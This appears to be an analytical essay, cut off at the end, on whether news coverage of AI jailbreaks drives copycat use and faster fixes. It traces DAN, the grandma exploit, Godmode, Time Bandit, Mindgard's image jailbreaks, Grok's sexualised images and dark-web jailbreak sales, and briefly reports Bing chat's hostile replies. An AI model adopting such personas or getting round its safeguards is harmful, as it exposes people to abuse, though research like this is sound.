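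In a 2024 post, the people behind one criminal chatbot complained that media coverage was harming them. They said their product was only an unrestricted chatbot, and that anyone could get the same or better results by using a well-known jailbreak on ChatGPT. If so, the press had made famous a product that offered buyers nothing new. The post includes no sales figures, so it can't show whether the coverage attracted customers or drove them away.

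AI is also a minor topic on Dread, one of the largest English-language forums on the dark web. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied nine hacking and fraud communities there. Terms related to AI, including jailbreaks, appear in 0.40% of posts and 0.27% of comments. The data run from February 2018 to January 2026, so more than half of the period predates ChatGPT. Interest was concentrated in communities where members exchange knowledge, while those for forged documents, bank fraud and money laundering had hardly taken up AI.

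Security companies describe a faster-moving market. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that on 10 June, the day after Anthropic released Fable 5, a member of a dark web forum claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt and found a way around its restrictions on security topics. He posted a demonstration and the complete jailbreak file. Fable 5's safeguards became a news story two days later, when Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to the model.

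The claim could have been false or exaggerated. ZeroFox warns that it cannot always verify its information, and it does not report testing the file. Bypassing a system prompt also does not necessarily defeat the classifiers that run alongside a model. On another forum, a member was still asking whether anyone had tried a jailbreak on the new models, and said that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram. ZeroFox found offers there for older Claude models but none for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

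Cato Networks, another security company, followed one seller for several months. Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, dates the seller's first post to 13 March. It was a free guide to jailbreaking Anthropic's Claude Opus, which he presented as a way to earn a reputation on a Russian-language crime forum. On 21 June, 100 days later, he returned with a product that scans websites for weaknesses and uses a jailbroken Claude model as one component. He gave the first 50 testers free access and looked for partners to help him make money from it.

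The seller said his product used a modified version of a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. The forum post that ZeroFox described had appeared only eleven days earlier, but neither company shows that the prompt came from there.

Cato published its account on 21 July, 130 days after the free guide. If that was the first public report, forum users had a lead of more than four months. But Maor's post also names the guide's techniques and summarises several of them, and anyone can read it without visiting a crime forum. The jailbreaks therefore circulated among criminals first, and a public write-up later amplified them.

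Both companies sell protection against such threats, so they have an interest in making them sound serious. Hughes and colleagues, who have no product to sell, found no significant evidence that beginners were successfully using jailbroken chatbots to learn hacking or build working tools. The forums do show that criminals look for jailbreaks without waiting for press coverage, but they offer much less evidence that the jailbreaks help them much.

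### A test that would separate forums from the press

None of these studies includes news stories as a variable. They can show that a jailbreak was on a forum by a certain date, and sometimes how popular it was, but not how much an article added to its spread. Suppose a jailbreak gains 200 users in a month on Reddit, and then a newspaper prints it and 20,000 more people try it. The press would account for 99% of the uptake, even though the forum came first. With the same order of events but different numbers, the press might account for almost none.

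To find out, a researcher could count how many people tried a jailbreak each day before and after a story, and compare the change with that of similar jailbreaks that got no coverage. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The calculation is simple:

effect of coverage = (covered jailbreak after − before) − (uncovered jailbreaks after − before)

Say that a jailbreak had 40 users a day in the week before an article and 120 in the week after, a rise of 80. Over the same two weeks, comparable jailbreaks that the press ignored went from 40 to 60, a rise of 20. The estimate is that the article added 60 users a day. Without the comparison, the researcher would have blamed the article for all 80. (These numbers are invented.)

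The researcher should count people rather than messages, because a few enthusiasts can send the same prompt hundreds of times. The count should include failed attempts, because if the company releases a fix the day after the story, successes will fall even if more people are trying the jailbreak. It should also include reworded copies, which Shen and colleagues' grouping method could identify. For each story, the researcher would record the date and how much of the jailbreak it revealed.

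Choosing the comparison group is the hardest part, because reporters tend to pick jailbreaks that are already spreading quickly. The jailbreaks that got no coverage must match the covered one in age, effectiveness and, most importantly, how fast they were growing before the article appeared. Researchers can check the match by repeating the calculation with a false publication date, such as two weeks before the real one. If this shows an effect, the groups were already diverging before the coverage, and the result for the real date is not trustworthy.

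Even a careful version of this comparison could go wrong. Someone who reads about one jailbreak may search for it and end up using another, which would raise use in the comparison group and hide part of the article's effect. A new model released the same week could also distort the results. If forum members discuss the article, the researcher would have to decide whether to count users who learned of the jailbreak from that discussion as part of the article's effect. They probably should be counted, since they would not have heard of it otherwise.

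AI companies could run this test on their own logs by checking whether people who tried a jailbreak after a story had ever tried one before. People trying one for the first time are the most likely copycats, so a sudden rise in their number would be better evidence of copycat use than a rise in total attempts.

Outsiders could try a small version with WildChat, which has the time of each conversation and a disguised internet address for each user. They would need a story published after 9 April 2023 about a jailbreak that people were already using on the service. Even then, only a very large jump in new users would stand out from ordinary variation. DAN's 531 users were spread over almost 13 months, or fewer than two new users a day.

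## Whether coverage recruits new users

DAN has one of the best-documented histories of any jailbreak that has reached the national press. It was on Reddit for almost two months before it made national news, and users and journalists dated most of the steps in between. If coverage recruits new users, some sign of it may appear around those dates.

### DAN on Reddit

The first DAN prompt appeared on 15 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, in r/ChatGPT, Reddit's largest forum for the chatbot. That date comes from *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture. The entry credits a user called Seabout, but the Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) and Insider's *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) credit a college student called Walker, who posted as "walkerspider".

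Walker's post rose to the top of the forum, and other users copied his trick and built on it. The Post says it got little attention elsewhere because ChatGPT itself was not yet well known. Within days some users found the prompt no longer worked, so they rewrote it and numbered the new versions. Know Your Meme dates DAN 2.0 to 16 December and DAN 3.0 to 9 January. Shen and colleagues' data miss the beginning of this, since their earliest DAN prompt dates from 8 January and comes from a different Reddit forum.

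On 4 February a user called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which added a threat to the role-play. The next day a Twitter user's post about it received almost 7,300 likes. CNBC's *ChatGPT's 'jailbreak' tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023) followed on 6 February.

This order makes it hard to isolate CNBC's effect. DAN was 53 days old by then, but the version that made the news was only two days old and was spreading quickly on Twitter. If we compared the weeks before and after 6 February, we would credit CNBC with growth that Twitter users had started.

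### What the stories gave readers

Other outlets soon followed. Tangermann's *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT* credited CNBC with spotting the jailbreak first. On 8 February, Dirks's *See How Reddit Users Have Unlocked the Dark Side of ChatGPT* retold CNBC's story for a security trade magazine. A day later, Slashdot's *ChatGPT Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* (2023) passed on a story from the games site Kotaku. Getahun's article appeared on 12 February and the Post's the following week. Much of this coverage was second-hand, so it widened the audience without adding much information.

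The stories differed in how much of the prompt they printed. Garbage Day, a newsletter about the internet, quoted some of it in *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT*, as did an Inverse article.

| Outlet or writer | Prompt text a reader could copy |
|---|---|
| CNBC | Opening lines of the December version |
| Tangermann | The same opening lines |
| The Washington Post | Opening lines of the December version |
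| Garbage Day | Other lines from the December version |
| Inverse | Part of a later version |
| Know Your Meme | The whole December version |
| Dirks | None, only a description of DAN 5.0 |
| Getahun | None |

Most of the prompt text CNBC printed came from the December version, which had begun to fail within days of its release, so anyone who copied it would have had an incomplete and outdated prompt. But CNBC also named DAN 5.0 and the forum where users were sharing it, so an interested reader could have found the full version in minutes.

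Even the full DAN prompt was unreliable by then. CNBC's reporters tried it and found that it worked "sporadically at best", as Reddit users were also reporting. SessionGloomy added a note to the original post saying that OpenAI might have weakened DAN 5.0. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* dates two successors, DAN 6.0 and a shorter prompt called SAM, to 7 February. The news stories were soon out of date, so people who wanted a working jailbreak had to follow the forum.

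Some of the coverage still made jailbreaking sound easy and fun. Tangermann told readers they only had to copy and paste, and called the results "mayhem" that his publication was "here for". Gorrell promised instructions in his headline, *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, although he also asked in the article whether the prompt really worked. Such headlines may draw people to jailbreaking even when the article contains no prompt to paste.

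### What the makers wanted

Attention was one of several motives for the makers of DAN. SessionGloomy told Getahun that DAN 5.0 was "just a fun task" to see whether it could get past OpenAI's filters and how popular the post would be compared with other DAN makers' posts. The same user told Inverse that jailbreaking was entertaining and almost a hobby.

Walker wanted to test ChatGPT's restrictions and show that they were not very strict. Other users were deliberately making "evil" versions of the chatbot, but he meant DAN to be neutral. He thought the restrictions blocked some harmless content, and David Blunk, who made DAN 3.0, also found the model too restrictive. Blunk told Getahun there was a "fun side" to getting it to break its rules, especially for people interested in computer security.

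These accounts partly support Phillips's concern that coverage rewards the people it features. SessionGloomy wanted an audience, but was already competing with other Reddit users before CNBC's story. Upvotes were enough to motivate at least five versions. Press attention may have increased the reward, and SessionGloomy told Getahun about a new jailbreak in development that was so "extreme" it might never be released. But someone already making jailbreaks for Reddit might well have made that one anyway.

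The makers also spoke to reporters after DAN had become famous, when they had reason to present themselves as harmless hobbyists. Their motives are a poor guide to those of the people who copied DAN, because the copiers did not have to invent anything and got no credit for DAN.

### What the figure of 200,000 counted

Several accounts of DAN's popularity included a figure of about 200,000 subscribers. The figure came from a CNBC story and counted all subscribers to r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum where people discussed everything from homework to programming. CNBC noted that many of the exchanges there were harmless or humorous.

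Others later repeated the figure, a count of people interested in ChatGPT, as a count of people interested in jailbreaking it. SoS-VO's *Jailbreak Trick Breaks ChatGPT Content Safeguards*, a summary of an item from the trade publication Dark Reading, describes a subreddit "devoted to the DAN prompt's ability" to get around the rules, with more than 200,000 subscribers. The mistake could have originated in Dark Reading or in the summary.

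Subscribing is also a weak sign of activity. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of posts on the forum did not rise with the number of subscribers. Forum members were a small part of ChatGPT's audience. Inquirer's *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported an average of about 13 million visitors a day in January 2023, based on data from the analytics firm Similarweb. The forum's entire membership equalled about 1.5% of that daily average.

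Direct evidence of use, such as the 531 DAN users in WildChat, points to much smaller numbers. Piet and colleagues took about 19,700 requests from the same dataset, checked by hand the ones that drew toxic answers, and found 54 jailbreaks. They would have missed any that drew a harmless answer, but even several times 54 would be a small share of the requests.

### Forum and search data

Dai and colleagues have the longest record of interest in DAN. They collected 137,154 r/ChatGPT posts from December 2022 to November 2025 and used a language model to label their topics. Posts about DAN or other persona exploits peaked at 2.0% of the total in March 2023 and had fallen to 0.3% by November 2025. Posts about jailbreak prompts and techniques fell similarly, from a peak of 3.8% to 0.4%.

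The method can't date this peak precisely enough to show that it followed the February news stories, although it appears to. For each topic, the researchers fitted a line that could change direction only on the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases. The first was 1 March 2023, so the method would also have placed a mid-February peak on 1 March. They also averaged each day's figures over 30 days, which blurs any jump in the days after CNBC's story. The trend was already rising before 1 March, but the analysis leaves out December 2022, when DAN first appeared, so it has no baseline from before DAN.

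The study was designed to find long-run changes in how people use ChatGPT, so none of this is a flaw in it. The researchers warn that their method is less suited to brief spikes, and they make no causal claims. They also excluded posts that users had deleted or moderators had removed, and jailbreak posts may have been more likely than ordinary ones to be deleted or removed.

Over the three years, the forum averaged 125 posts a day in this dataset. At that rate, a 2.0% share is two or three posts a day, although the forum may have been busier than usual in early 2023. DAN posts were therefore a small part of the forum even after the press coverage. But each post could have had thousands of readers, and many people who tried DAN would never have posted about it.

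Complaints about censorship and content rules lasted much longer than interest in DAN, making up 5.9% of posts in January 2023 and 5.4% in November 2025. Many users evidently still disliked the restrictions after they stopped posting about DAN, the best-known way around them. Some may have moved to specialist forums, and others may have lost interest as DAN stopped working.

Throughout the history of r/ChatGPT, about half of each day's posts came from people posting there for the first time. Many of the people in any discussion would therefore have been new, with or without a news story. New names in the DAN discussions after 6 February would not be enough to show that coverage recruited them.

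A rise in the forum's subscribers after CNBC wrote about DAN doesn't show that the story recruited them, either. ChatGPT's daily visitors had already more than doubled between December and January, so the forum would probably have grown in February without any jailbreak.

Search data could help show when interest in DAN rose, because people who read about it and wanted to try it would probably have searched for the prompt. But Google Trends gives only relative search volumes, as Stewart (2023) points out in *How popular is ChatGPT?*. A curve for "ChatGPT DAN" might show whether interest jumped on 5 February, after the popular tweet, or on 6 February, after CNBC's story, but not how many people searched or how many of them used what they found.

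DAN later became popular again without a new version from Reddit. In March 2024, according to Know Your Meme, videos of people flirting with a DAN persona in ChatGPT's voice mode spread on TikTok. The persona seemed to be based on DAN 5.0, which was by then more than a year old. Entertainers introduced it to a new audience by showing what it did, as some of the news stories had.

### The grandma exploit

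The "grandma" exploit, a persona exploit in which the model plays a grandmother, became famous in April 2023, when people used it on Clyde, a chatbot on the messaging service Discord. News sites covered it within days, and the contrast between a kindly old woman and dangerous instructions made it a good story.

Readers need less information to use the grandma exploit than to use DAN. The later DAN prompts were long, and users kept adjusting the wording, so a description of DAN was of limited use without the text. The idea behind the grandma exploit fits in a sentence, and anyone who understands it can write a version, even if the reporter leaves out the original prompt.

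The exploit still worked on some models almost two years later. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks* reports that in early 2025 the security company KELA used it successfully on Qwen 2.5-VL, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released that week. KELA also got past Qwen's safeguards with older "evil" personas that it had just tried on DeepSeek's R1 model. OpenAI had already patched ChatGPT against two of these personas.

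KELA's result shows that publicity can have effects long after a story runs, but not that the 2023 coverage recruited anyone. Security researchers collect known jailbreaks, so KELA would probably have had this one without the press. But a reader who remembered the grandmother from 2023 could try the same idea on each new chatbot, including models whose developers had no part in the original story. A count of attempts in the week after publication would not include these later attempts.

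The SecurityWeek article gave new publicity to an old exploit. It briefly described the idea and named a model the exploit worked on. Readers who already knew the exploit may have found the model's name more useful than the description.

### The Grok image wave

In December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Grok often complied with plain requests, so many of the images needed no jailbreak, although the episode is sometimes mentioned alongside jailbreaks.

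Tests described in Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) show that Grok's safeguards were so weak that users hardly needed a clever prompt to get past them. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82%). Five days later it did so for 29 of 43 (67%), even when the reporters running the test told it that the people shown had not consented.

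Malwarebytes also cites the non-profit AI Forensics, which gathered 50,000 tweets asking Grok for images and 20,000 of the resulting images. AI Forensics reports that 53% of the images were explicit. Of those, 81% were of women and 2% were of people under 18.

News stories, Musk's posts and the example of other users could all have increased the number of requests. Musk has far more followers on X than any newspaper, and he controlled both the chatbot and the platform. People made their requests in public, so even users who hadn't seen the news stories or Musk's posts could learn the method, and see that it worked, from someone else's request and Grok's reply.

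The tests and the AI Forensics sample can't separate these causes. The tests measured how often Grok complied, and the sample shows what images users made, but neither shows when requests began to rise. Comparing daily counts of requests with the dates of the first news stories and of Musk's posts about the images would help. If requests had multiplied before either, the most likely cause would be users copying one another. If they had jumped within hours of a post by Musk but before the press reacted, the press could at most have added to an increase that had already begun.

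The case also shows a limit to withholding prompts. When a model complies with a plain request, a reporter has no special wording to leave out, and readers who learn that it complies know enough to do the same. But not reporting the abuse would have hidden it from the people in the pictures and from regulators, while users of X could still see how to do it.

### Evidence from suicide reporting

The best measurements of copying after news coverage come from research on suicide. Public authorities register deaths whether or not the press reports them, so researchers can compare the number of suicides before and after a story. In 2020 Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled such studies in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, published in the medical journal BMJ.

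They expressed the results as rate ratios:

rate ratio = suicide rate after the coverage ÷ suicide rate expected without it

Suicides rose by 13% after the media reported a celebrity's suicide (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). The studies typically followed deaths for about four weeks. When the reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by 30% (95% confidence interval 18% to 44%). For reporting on suicide in general, each additional article was associated with a 0.2% change, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

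The larger rise in deaths by the reported method suggests that some people copied the method from the coverage. If coverage had only made suicide more likely in general, deaths by every method should have risen by about the same proportion. This is the strongest reason to expect that the effect of a story about a jailbreak will depend on the details it reveals as well as on its being published.

But the 30% does not measure the effect of naming the method, which would require comparing similar deaths where the press named the method with ones where it did not. It also covers only suicides by a single method, while the 13% covers all suicides. The figure for general reporting does not prove that ordinary reporting is harmless, because it measures the effect of one more article, usually over a day or so, while the celebrity figures cover a whole burst of coverage over several weeks.

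Like news stories about suicide, stories about jailbreaks can draw attention to something a reader had not been considering and supply a detail to copy. Fame also seems to matter in both cases. The clearest effects in the suicide research followed the deaths of celebrities, and DAN, the most famous jailbreak, had more users in WildChat than others that worked better.

The two are otherwise very different. People who die by suicide after a report are often already vulnerable, and some identify with the person who died. Most people who tried DAN were probably curious, and an attempt took a minute. Copying could therefore be far more common for jailbreaks, and far less serious. Most adults already know of common suicide methods, so a report mainly brings one to mind, whereas a story about a jailbreak may tell readers something they could not have worked out. But a company can block a jailbreak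 the day after the story runs.

For these reasons, nobody should apply the 13% or 30% figure to jailbreaks. The research makes copycat use plausible, which is a reason to record what each story revealed, but we can't use it to estimate how many of CNBC's readers opened ChatGPT and tried DAN. An editorial rule can still be sensible when the size of the effect is uncertain.

### How readers become users

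Reporters are the clearest examples of people who tried DAN because they had heard about it. CNBC's staff found the prompts on Reddit and used them to ask for praise of Donald Trump and a violent haiku. They needed no technical skill and no wish to do harm. Some of their readers presumably did the same. The requests that Tangermann collected from Reddit, which included asking DAN what one plus one was, were no more harmful.

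Since a reader has to want to try the jailbreak and also get hold of a prompt, the number of people a story recruits is roughly:

new users = readers × share who want to try it × share of those who get a prompt

A new user is someone who would not have tried the jailbreak without the story. Suppose, using invented shares, that a million people read a story and 1% of them, or 10,000, want to try the jailbreak as a result. If the story only reports that the jailbreak exists, perhaps a fifth of them will search until they find the prompt, which makes 2,000 new users. If the story prints the prompt, perhaps four fifths will paste it into a chatbot, which makes 8,000. Printing the prompt quadruples the number of new users, but leaving it out still produces some.

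Whether printing a jailbreak prompt recruits more users depends on the jailbreak. DAN 5.0 was easy to find on a public forum, and most of the prompt text in news stories came from an older version, so printing it probably added few users beyond those attracted by the name and the headlines. For the grandma exploit, a description was almost as useful as the prompt, so leaving out the prompt would have made little difference unless the reporter also left out the idea.

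In July 2026 Malwarebytes described, in general terms, a method that the security company Mindgard had used to get violent images from ChatGPT. It chose not to link to Mindgard's post, partly because the images could upset readers and partly because OpenAI had apparently not yet responded to Mindgard's report when the post came out. Determined readers could still have found the post by searching for it, but those who might have followed a link out of curiosity probably would not have bothered.

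Printing the prompt would matter most for a jailbreak that is long, still works and is known to as few people as the Anarchy prompts were in the spring of 2023. A reader who learned only that such a jailbreak existed would be unlikely to find or reinvent it.

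## Whether attention makes companies act sooner

Supporters of publicity predict that a company that has ignored a private report will act once reporters take an interest. Eight cases from 2022 to 2026 have enough known dates for a rough check of this prediction. Companies seldom announce when they change their safeguards, so "by" in the table marks the latest possible date of an event.

| Case | Discovery | Private report | First story | First fix | Result |
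|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chat's hostile replies | By 23 November 2022 | None known, but a tester complained on a Microsoft forum | 14 February 2023 | Months of tuning, then caps on 17 February 2023 | Caps stopped long chats; Microsoft loosened them four days later |
| ChatGPT's limits on describing pictures | By 21 November 2023 | 21 November or 5 December 2023 | None known; public advisory on 13 December 2023 | None recorded | Details public with no known fix |
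| Godmode custom GPT | By 29 May 2024 | None known | Within hours of its release on 29 May 2024 | Within hours of its release | OpenAI removed it |
| Mozilla bounty jailbreak | Not known | Not known | Soon after Mozilla's own post | Apparently before the story | Reporters could not reproduce it |
| Time Bandit | November 2024 | From November 2024; through CERT on 16 December | 30 January 2025 | By 30 January 2025, according to CERT | Still usable with small changes |
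| Mindgard's ChatGPT images | By May 2026 | May 2026 | By 19 June 2026 | By 19 June 2026 | Small changes still worked |
| Fable 5 | By 11 June 2026 | To Anthropic, then to the government on 11 June | 12 June 2026 | Model offline on 12 June; new classifier by 30 June | Classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases |
| Mindgard's Grok images | By July 2026 | Not known | July 2026 | None announced | Worked for Mindgard but not for reporters |

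In six of the eight cases, the company had apparently acted by the third day after the first story. That count may overstate the effect of publicity, because in several of those cases the company was already working on the problem or was under pressure from someone other than a reporter.

### Bing chat

Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of testers. In long conversations it sometimes became hostile or emotional. Prakash (2023) mentions an exchange in which the chatbot told a Washington Post journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry". Users could trigger this behavior without a jailbreak, so the case is only a rough parallel. Still, as with a jailbreak, Microsoft could either restrict the product at once or slowly improve the model.

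Willison (2024), in *Notes from Bing Chat*, lists coverage on three consecutive days: an Ars Technica story on 14 February, his own post on the 15th and a New York Times column on the 16th. On the 17th Microsoft limited each chat to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, where a turn is one question and one answer. Reuters, in *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session*, noted that the limits came days after media reports of potentially dangerous answers.

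Microsoft had received warnings much earlier. A tester in India described the problem on a company forum on 23 November 2022, 86 days before the caps. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes a reply from those trials that called a user "irrelevant and doomed". Microsoft had spent months tuning the models to stop such answers, according to The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023).

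Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* had also identified a cause: chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. It said the company might add a tool for starting over. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* gave the same reason for the caps and added that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages.

Capping the length of a chat is far easier than retraining a model, and Microsoft could have done it at launch. It waited until the week of the stories, which suggests that it had hoped to avoid caps and adopted them because of the coverage. The launch itself could also explain the caps, because testers in 169 countries must have produced many more long conversations than the earlier trials. Publicity probably brought the caps forward, but the only evidence for that is the timing. Microsoft raised the limits to six turns a chat and 60 a day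 the following Tuesday, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*.

Microsoft also reacted quickly to something more like a jailbreak that week. On 8 February a student, Kevin Liu, got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt. His wording had stopped working by the 10th, when Ars Technica published *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). The story can't have prompted the change, though a question from its reporter might have. Liu suspected only "a slight content filter tweak", and he soon got around it.

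### Godmode

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with their own instructions and shares with others. On 29 May 2024, someone known on X as Pliny the Prompter released one called Godmode with a jailbreak built in, so people who opened it did not need to find or paste a prompt.

The post spread on X and the news site Futurism covered it. OpenAI removed Godmode within hours of its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024). This is the fastest response in the table, but it required no engineering because OpenAI hosted Godmode on its own site and could take it down. A writer for BGR, a technology news site, was "certain" that OpenAI had also taken steps against similar custom GPTs, but offered no evidence.

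Nobody is known to have reported Godmode privately, so we can't compare private reporting with publicity. OpenAI could have learned of it from X as easily as from Futurism. The case does show that a jailbreak can be easiest to use in the few hours when it is news. If many readers opened Godmode before OpenAI removed it, even a very quick response would have come too late to prevent most of the copycat use.

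### Private reports to OpenAI

OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded jailbreaks when it opened in April 2023. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (2023) shows the effect of that rule. The initiative, which passes reports of flaws to the companies concerned, had reported a way around ChatGPT's limits on what it would write about the subjects of a picture. OpenAI replied on 5 December that this kind of flaw was out of scope, but that it would pass the report to the appropriate team. The next day the initiative told OpenAI that it would publish, and it did so a week later.

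The advisory gives two dates for the first report, 21 November and 5 December, so OpenAI had either 22 or eight days before publication. OpenAI had replied promptly by 5 December, but the advisory records no fix before or after publication.

The researcher David Kuszmar had more trouble getting an answer about Time Bandit, a ChatGPT jailbreak he found in November 2024. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI referred him to the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd, and that the FBI and other US authorities showed no interest. He then tried OpenAI again with the security news site BleepingComputer, without success. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) finally reached OpenAI.

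A reporter's involvement therefore failed to get the company to act in this case, and an intermediary succeeded before publishing anything. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) appeared on 30 January, 45 days after OpenAI was notified on 16 December. The threat of publicity may still have mattered, since OpenAI presumably knew that the center publishes what it receives. That fits Schneier's view that private reports work when the vendor expects publication to follow.

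It is less clear what OpenAI had fixed by then. The advisory describes the flaw as mitigated, but BleepingComputer found that the jailbreak still worked that morning, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*. In the center's tests, ChatGPT removed the prompt for breaking the rules and then answered it anyway. Going by the advisory, the fix took at most 45 days from the center's notice, but going by BleepingComputer's test, it took longer.

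Another ChatGPT jailbreak may have stopped working before the press wrote about it. Marco Figueroa published it through 0Din, a bounty programme for AI flaws that Mozilla launched in June 2024. In *ChatGPT Jailbreak*, SecurityWeek reports that it could not reproduce the jailbreak and infers that OpenAI had patched it. If so, SecurityWeek's story cannot have caused the fix, though Figueroa's earlier post may have.

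A few failed attempts are also weak evidence of a fix, because jailbreaks don't work every time. A jailbreak that succeeds on 20% of attempts will fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). To find out whether a company has fixed a jailbreak, reporters need to try it dozens of times, ideally both before and after the supposed fix.

OpenAI's response to findings by the British company Mindgard in 2026 comes closest to what supporters of publicity predict. In May, Mindgard told OpenAI that a slightly altered version of a popular joke prompt could make ChatGPT produce violent and sexual images. Malwarebytes reports that OpenAI had apparently not replied to Mindgard by the time Mindgard published its findings on 22 June, but did answer a query from the BBC.

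OpenAI's answer was public by 19 June, when TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) repeated it from the BBC. OpenAI said it had added measures to block such requests, but Mindgard's researchers said small changes to the prompt still worked. Mindgard had sent its private report in May, 19 to 49 days before 19 June, depending on the exact date.

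The BBC got an answer when the researchers had not, but that doesn't show that its question led to the fix. Press officers answer reporters, and they may have described work that OpenAI's engineers began in May without telling Mindgard. If the engineers started only after the BBC got in touch, the case would be strong evidence that publicity makes companies act sooner. OpenAI could settle the matter by releasing the dates when it assigned the report to someone and when it changed the safeguard.

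### Grok

A month later, Mindgard showed that the same jailbreak worked on Grok, by then owned by SpaceXAI. Axios's *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment. The researchers sent Axios a video of the jailbreak working over the weekend, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios's reporters tried it. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

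The refusals might reflect a partial fix, an existing safeguard that usually works, or luck. SpaceXAI has not commented, so we can't tell which. We also can't tell from OpenAI's reply to the BBC when the company did the work.

The June coverage had given every company with an image generator a reason to test its own product. Whether or not SpaceXAI noticed, it had not fully closed the gap by July. The argument that bad press produces fixes depends on the company minding the coverage, and SpaceXAI may have had less reason to mind than OpenAI. Grok's terms of service warn users that some answers may contain sexual situations or violence, whereas OpenAI's forbid erotica and extreme gore.

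### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The next day, a member of a dark web forum claimed to have bypassed some of its restrictions, but neither the government's account nor Anthropic's connects that claim to what followed.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing the model that week. They found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The government learned of the finding by chance, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy told Bessent that he was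 worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from Anthropic's rivals.

It may not have been entirely chance. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

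On Friday afternoon the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 pm.

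#### The government's account

The administration argues that Anthropic would not deal with a serious problem. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, wrote the next day that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's argument that a bypass is serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. He said the government had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

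Other officials were harsher. One spoke of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and a source familiar with the calls said Anthropic had dismissed the first warnings. A source describing the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access.

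#### Anthropic's account

Anthropic denies that it refused to fix anything. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only the demand to pull the model within 90 minutes. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and believed the order was a misunderstanding.

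The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nobody can retrain and test a classifier in 90 minutes, so a demand to fix or withdraw the model by then was in practice a demand to withdraw it. Anthropic could have declined to withdraw the model while remaining willing to work on a fix, and officials could have taken this as a refusal.

The two sides disagree about the danger. Fox Business reports that officials claim the workaround unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got the model to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried could write the demonstration code, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models.

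Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ordinarily ask. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* quotes her calling the order "an own goal". Anthropic ran the tests and chose to consult her, so neither the tests nor her opinion is independent evidence. But both are more specific than anything the government said publicly, and the order itself contained no technical details. Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

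#### The new classifier and the return

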